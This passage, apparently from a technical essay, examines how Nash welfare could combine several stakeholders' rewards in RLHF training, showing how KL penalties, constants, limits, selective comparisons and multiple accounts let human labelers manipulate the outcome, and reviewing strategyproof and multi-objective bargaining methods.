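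All this depends on people reaching an equilibrium. Brânzei and colleagues prove that one exists if utilities are concave and continuous and everyone always benefits from more of every good. But how A should spend her budget depends on how B spends his, so she has to predict his spending or adjust over repeated rounds. Under Partial Allocation she would only need to know her own preferences.

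## Nash welfare in AI training with many stakeholders' rewards

People who help to train a language model usually choose between two answers to the same prompt rather than report utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program turns these choices into numerical rewards that the model learns to maximize. If each stakeholder has a separate set of rewards, a developer can combine the sets with Nash welfare. But the choices don't determine the zero point of any set, and a stakeholder can change the unit of her rewards by how she chooses.

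### What comparisons reveal

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, it gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z, when the prompt is s, as

$$
P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r(s,y) - r(s,z)\,]}}
$$

The program adjusts the rewards r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A person is expected to choose the answer with the higher reward 73 percent of the time if the two rewards are 1 apart, and 95 percent of the time if they are 3 apart.

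Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the formula, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ between prompts. Rawat gives the example of deciding when to replace an engine. At low mileage, the reward is 1 for keeping the engine and −0.5 for replacing it. A common method of inferring rewards from a trained policy gives 0.24 and −1.26. Both are 0.76 too low, so the gap is still 1.5. At high mileage, both inferred rewards are 0.10 too high, and more comparisons would not reveal either shift.

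Adding a constant to one stakeholder's rewards can change which policy has the highest product of rewards, as in the earlier example where adding ten to A's utilities made the unequal outcome win. It can't change which policy has the highest sum, because it changes every policy's score by the same amount.

The comparisons do determine a unit, but it reflects how consistently the person answers. Suppose A's rewards for three answers are 1, 0.5 and 0. These rewards imply that she chooses the first over the second 62 percent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 73 percent of the time. If she answers more consistently and the figures rise to 82, 82 and 95 percent, the program fits rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0. Her rewards have tripled, but her ranking and the relative size of the gaps are unchanged.

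A careful labeler's rewards can therefore end up three times as large as a hurried labeler's, even if both have the same preferences and neither is trying to influence anything. A labeler who always chooses the same way has no finite best fit, because larger rewards always make her choices more probable. The program then needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which sets the scale of hers.

Standard RLHF avoids separate units by pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model. How much each person counts then depends on how the training data weight the sources. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, at the pooled solution, giving a source slightly more weight has an effect on total welfare that averages to zero across sources. The effect for a particular source may not be zero, so changing the weights could still raise total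 welfare. Nash welfare can't use a pooled model because it needs a separate number for each stakeholder.

### Gains over a reference policy

RLHF already has a natural candidate for the baseline. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. Write J_i(π) for the average reward that policy π earns from stakeholder i over all the prompts. Her gain is

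$$
G_i(\pi) = J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

Suppose the program fits k·r(s,y) + c(s) instead of r(s,y), where k is positive and c(s) can be different for every prompt. Her average reward from any policy becomes k times as large, plus the average of c(s). This second part is the same for both policies, so it disappears when we subtract, and

$$
\tilde G_i(\pi) = k\,G_i(\pi)
$$

The factor k then multiplies the product of gains for every policy equally, as it did for Bill and Jack. For example, suppose A's reward is 1 for her favourite kind of answer and 0 for any other. The reference policy gives her favourite 20 percent of the time and a new policy 60 percent, so her average reward rises by 0.4. If the program fits rewards of 17 and 7 instead, the averages become 9 and 13, and her gain is 4.

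The constants cancel only if both policies face the same prompts. In a long conversation, the model's early answers affect what the user writes next, so a new policy and the reference policy may face different later prompts. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt avoids this problem, because each opening prompt then has only one constant.

Measuring gains this way also causes a problem at the start of training. The reference policy gives everyone a gain of zero, so the logarithm of each gain is undefined there. The product is defined, but with two or more stakeholders its slope is zero, so it doesn't show which way to change the policy. Training must first find some policy that is better for everyone. The same problem arises in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which deals with several training losses instead of people. Its method runs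 a competition between the losses until they reach an equilibrium, fixes that equilibrium as the baseline, and starts maximizing the product of improvements from there.

### Where training brings the unit back

Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from the reference policy, because it can otherwise get high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, D, which measures how much the policy's distribution of answers differs from the reference policy's.

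If the penalty is outside the logarithms, the program maximizes

$$
\sum_i \log G_i(\pi) - \beta D(\pi)
$$

Multiplying A's rewards by k adds log k to this for every policy and changes nothing else. But if the program first subtracts the penalty from each stakeholder's reward, A's term becomes

$$
\log\big(k\,G_A - \beta D\big) = \log k + \log\left(G_A - \frac{\beta D}{k}\right)
$$

Her factor no longer cancels, because it divides her penalty.

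A weighted sum of rewards whose weights add up to 1 is the same whether a penalty is subtracted from each reward or once from the total. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) subtracts one penalty from users' average utility, while *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from each of several rewards before taking a weighted combination. If a developer replaced the second kind of sum with a sum of logarithms and left the penalty in place, the penalty inside each logarithm would remove the scale invariance that a sum of logarithms otherwise has.

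To see how much this matters, suppose A's share of control is worth x to her and B's is worth 1 − x to him, both measured as gains over the reference policy. Suppose also that every division of control is equally far from the reference, with a penalty of 0.2. If A multiplies her rewards by k, the product is

$$
(kx - 0.2)(1 - x - 0.2)
$$

which peaks at x = 0.4 + 0.1/k. An honest report gives A half. Multiplying her rewards by ten lowers her share to 0.41, and halving them raises it to 0.6. The penalty works like a baseline of 0.2/k, so A gains by making her rewards small. As k falls towards 1/4, her share approaches 0.8. Below that, no division of control appears to benefit both of them after the penalty. With comparisons, she can make her rewards small by answering less consistently.

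Other common adjustments also break the invariance. The table shows A's share when B is honest.

| What the program does | A halves her rewards | A is honest | A multiplies by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the product of gains | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subtracts a penalty of 0.2 from each gain | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adds 0.1 to each gain | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Limits each gain to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
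| Limits each weight to 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row is the earlier repair for utilities of zero. It rewards exaggeration because the constant has less effect on larger reported utilities. In the fourth row, exaggeration hurts A. She reports a gain of 10x, which reaches the limit at x = 0.1, so giving her more does not raise the program's objective.

The last row involves the weights implied by the product. As in Nash's example, each person's weight is one divided by her gain, so someone with a small gain needs a large weight. When A halves her rewards, she would need a weight of 4 to keep half of the control, so limiting weights to 3 leaves her with a third of it.

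A limit on gains can also benefit a stakeholder who understates her rewards. Suppose one policy gives A and B gains of 4 each, and another gives A 9 and B 2. The second policy has the higher product, 18 to 16. If the program limits each gain to 5, the second policy's product falls to 10 and the program chooses the first. A can make it choose the second again by halving her rewards, because her gains of 2 and 4.5 are then both under the limit.

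Setting a minimum is safer than adding a constant, because it doesn't affect gains above the minimum. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this when splitting the reward for a whole answer among its sentences, which it treats as bargainers. It replaces any utility below a small positive number with that number before taking the logarithm. However, if a stakeholder's rewards were on so small a scale that all her gains fell below the minimum, they would have no effect on the result.

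The same method shows how a later step can make the result depend on scale even when the bargaining is scale invariant. This step gives each sentence a share of the reward in proportion to its utility. If two unrelated sentences have utilities of 1 each, they get half each. If one sentence's influence on the reward is then multiplied by ten, the bargaining still produces the same combined direction, but that sentence's utility becomes 10 and its share becomes 10/11. This does no harm here, because all the sentences' numbers come from a single reward model and a sentence has no interests. If people received something in proportion to their reported utilities, they would have a reason to inflate those reports.

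Another option is to standardize each reward separately before combining them. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the others. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes a variant called GDPO that does this for each reward separately and then adds the results. If the program subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, each reward's zero point and unit cancel out, even though the method uses a sum. But a prompt on which A barely has a preference then counts as much as one she cares about a great deal.

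### What a stakeholder can still influence

Measuring gains over a reference policy is only as fair as the policy itself. That policy often comes from training a model to imitate example answers, so whoever writes the examples affects everyone's baseline. Suppose A supplies most of them, and the resulting policy is worth 0.4 to her and 0.1 to B. The formula for shifted baselines then gives her a share of (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/2, or 0.65, after bargaining, even though she hasn't lied in any comparison.

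If developers train in rounds and use the latest model as the new reference policy each time, A's gains in one round become part of her baseline in the next. A lie that works once can therefore keep benefiting her even if she is honest afterward.

She can also choose which comparisons to make. Rawat points out that comparisons reveal differences in reward only for the answers they cover. Suppose A compares funny answers with one another and serious answers with one another, but never a funny answer with a serious one. We could then add any constant to her rewards for all the funny answers without changing any prediction. If the reference policy writes serious answers and the new policy writes funny ones, her comparisons don't determine how much she would gain, so her apparent gain depends on the default the program uses for the missing difference.

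A developer can prevent this by choosing the pairs and including answers from the reference policy in many of them. But A can still answer those comparisons as if she had little preference and answer the rest decisively. The program then estimates that the reference policy is nearly as good for her as the alternatives, which raises her baseline. This is a lie about relative preferences, so scale invariance doesn't stop it.

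Finally, A can take part under several names. If she enters as k stakeholders with the same preferences, the product becomes

$$
x^k(1-x)
$$

which peaks at x = k/(k + 1). With three accounts she gets three quarters of the control, and with nine she gets 90 percent. Giving each of her accounts an exponent of 1/k would restore the equal split, but only if the developer knows that they all belong to her.

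Legitimate groups raise the same question. If a developer fits one reward model for each group of users and gives the groups equal exponents in the Nash product, a group of ten people counts as much as a group of a thousand, and a group can gain influence by splitting in two. Making exponents proportional to membership removes the gain from splitting, but then a group can gain influence by registering fake members. The developer needs a rule for who counts and can't derive it from the comparisons.

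### Manipulating existing RLHF methods

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses small examples to prove that two methods for combining several people's rewards are not strategyproof. MaxMin-RLHF fits several reward models and, as *MPO* (2025) describes it, maximizes the lowest one. Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximizes the sum of people's rewards while allowing for errors in estimating them. The examples assume perfect estimates and leave out the KL penalty.

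In the MaxMin example, each answer has two features, which we can call humour and detail. The first answer scores 1/2 on both, and the second scores 3/4 on humour and 0 on detail. A cares only about humour, so the answers are worth 1/2 and 3/4 to her. B cares about both features equally, so they are worth 1/2 and 3/8 to him. The lowest reward is 1/2 for the first answer and 3/8 for the second, so MaxMin picks the first.

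If A claims to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, her reported rewards become 0 and 3/4. The second answer now has the higher minimum, 3/8 against 0, and her true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (This assumes that the method must pick one answer. If it can mix them, the lie raises her reward only to 0.64.)

This lie misstates A's relative preferences, but in this example she could also succeed by strategic rescaling. If she halves her reported rewards to 1/4 and 3/8, the minimum reward is 1/4 for the first answer and 3/8 for the second, so the method picks the second. Her true reward is then 3/4, even if the method can mix the answers.

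The Nash product, with zero as the baseline, would already pick the second answer if both reported honestly, because 3/4 × 3/8 is greater than 1/2 × 1/2. A then has no reason to lie, but B does. If B claims to care only about detail, the first answer appears to be worth 1/2 to him and the second 0. The product then switches to the first answer, and his true reward rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

The example for Pessimistic Social Welfare uses the same two answers, but there B really does care only about detail. The next table extends that example to three rules and to lies that change only the unit of A's reward. It shows A's true reward when the policy can mix the two answers.

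| Rule | Honest | Triples her rewards | Divides them by 3 | Claims to dislike detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nash product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the lie that the paper uses. A still gains from this lie under the product, but less than under the sum. Here the minimum limits the gain slightly better than the product does.

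The paper also proves that any strategyproof method with n labelers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/n of the best possible total reward, however many comparisons it has. The proof turns elections into training problems and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one of ten labelers always gets her favourite answer, which is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the rest. If her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to each of the others, picking it would produce almost ten times as much total reward.

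To do better, the paper also assumes that the policy can raise or lower each feature of its answers independently of the others. Its mechanism, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates separately how much each labeler values each feature, then takes the median across labelers for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible medians.

With exact estimates, only the sign of each median matters. If the median for humour is positive, the policy is as funny as it can be. Someone who likes humour gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive number doesn't change the median's sign, and she could reverse it only by claiming to dislike humour. Multiplying all her values by ten doesn't change any signs, so this mechanism also resists strategic rescaling. But it ignores intensity, so a narrow majority that slightly prefers humour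 can outvote a minority that strongly dislikes it.

With real comparisons, a labeler may still gain by lying because the estimates contain errors. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. It also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover all the policies that might result, not just the best one. The guarantee is weak for a labeler whose comparisons hardly cover a feature.

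Other researchers, including Park and colleagues in 2024, have proposed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids payments because they are often impractical.

### Bargaining among objectives

Most recent work that brings Nash bargaining into AI training applies it to competing objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, rather than to people. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explicitly describes a bargaining problem as the optimization of several objectives with a reference point. The mathematics is the same for people, but people can lie about their rewards and be wronged by a bad outcome, so success with objectives tells us little about how the Nash product would perform with strategic stakeholders.

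The best-known method, Nash-MTL, comes from a 2022 paper by Navon and colleagues about training one network on several tasks. As *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains, the tasks bargain over each small update to the network, and the disagreement point is no update at all. Let g_i be the gradient for task i, the direction in which its performance improves fastest. An update d then improves task i by approximately g_i · d, and the method looks for the update of limited size that maximizes

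$$
\sum_i \log(g_i \cdot d)
$$

The solution is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, with weights inversely proportional to the tasks' improvements. Multiplying a task's score by ten makes its gradient ten times as long and its weight a tenth as large, so the update stays the same.

However, the baseline moves with every update. Nash-MTL maximizes the product of improvements within each step, which does not necessarily lead to the policy with the largest product of gains over the original model. To maximize Nash welfare relative to a fixed reference policy, a developer would have to track each stakeholder's total gain.

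Lu and Jiang adapted Nash-MTL to language models as part of a comparison of nine ways to combine objectives. Their version is not exactly scale-invariant, for two of the reasons described above: it includes the KL penalty in each objective's gradient, and it limits every weight to 1,000. Neither feature is likely to matter much in their experiments, because the penalty's coefficient is only 0.001 and all the scores lie between 0 and 1. But suppose two people, A and B, have gradients that point in unrelated directions, and A's rewards are so small that her gradient has a length of 0.0001. She would need a weight of 10,000 to have as much influence as B. The limit of 1,000 would give her only a tenth of B's influence, and she could make up the difference by multiplying her rewards by ten.

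In Lu and Jiang's main experiments, models solved mathematics problems and received separate scores for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Simple rules produced all three scores. An answer counted as concise, for instance, if it was shorter than the model's average answer so far. Lu and Jiang tested the nine methods and one of their own on three small models, in 30 runs. They counted interference in a run if one objective fell well below its peak while another kept improving.

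By this measure, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of these runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, and on both models accuracy under Nash-MTL ended at least 10 percentage points below its peak. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while a plain weighted sum did not. The pattern was similar when the experiment was repeated with GRPO, where 21 of the 30 runs showed interference. These were single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

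Accuracy fell even though an exact Nash-MTL update improves every objective at least slightly. The program estimates the gradients from a sample of answers, solves for the weights approximately, and takes steps of finite size, so bargaining over each step did not protect accuracy over the whole course of training. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of method did.

Tan and colleagues also describe their method as a cooperative game, whose players are preferences such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The method doesn't maximize a product, and it sometimes ignores an objective's losses for a while if the others gain enough. This is close to the opposite of giving priority to the objective that gains least.

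In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), two copies of a language model play characters with conflicting aims and talk until another model judges that they have agreed on a plan. This is closer to a negotiation between people, but both characters come from the researchers' list, and training rewards successful negotiation without computing anyone's gain over a baseline.

Nash's name also appears in work unrelated to Nash welfare. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes methods that look for a Nash equilibrium between two policies competing to write the preferred answer. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. This criterion gives no special protection to a minority, because a policy that 60 percent of people prefer on every prompt wins 60 percent of its comparisons, however much the other 40 percent dislike it.

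None of these experiments tests strategic rescaling directly by multiplying one stakeholder's rewards and checking whether the trained model changes. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by simulating several stakeholders' comparisons, training a model on them, and then repeating the training after making one stakeholder answer more decisively. If the program maximizes the product of gains over a fixed reference policy, the two models should differ no more than two runs with different random seeds. A larger difference would suggest a misplaced penalty, constant or limit, or errors in estimating the rewards.
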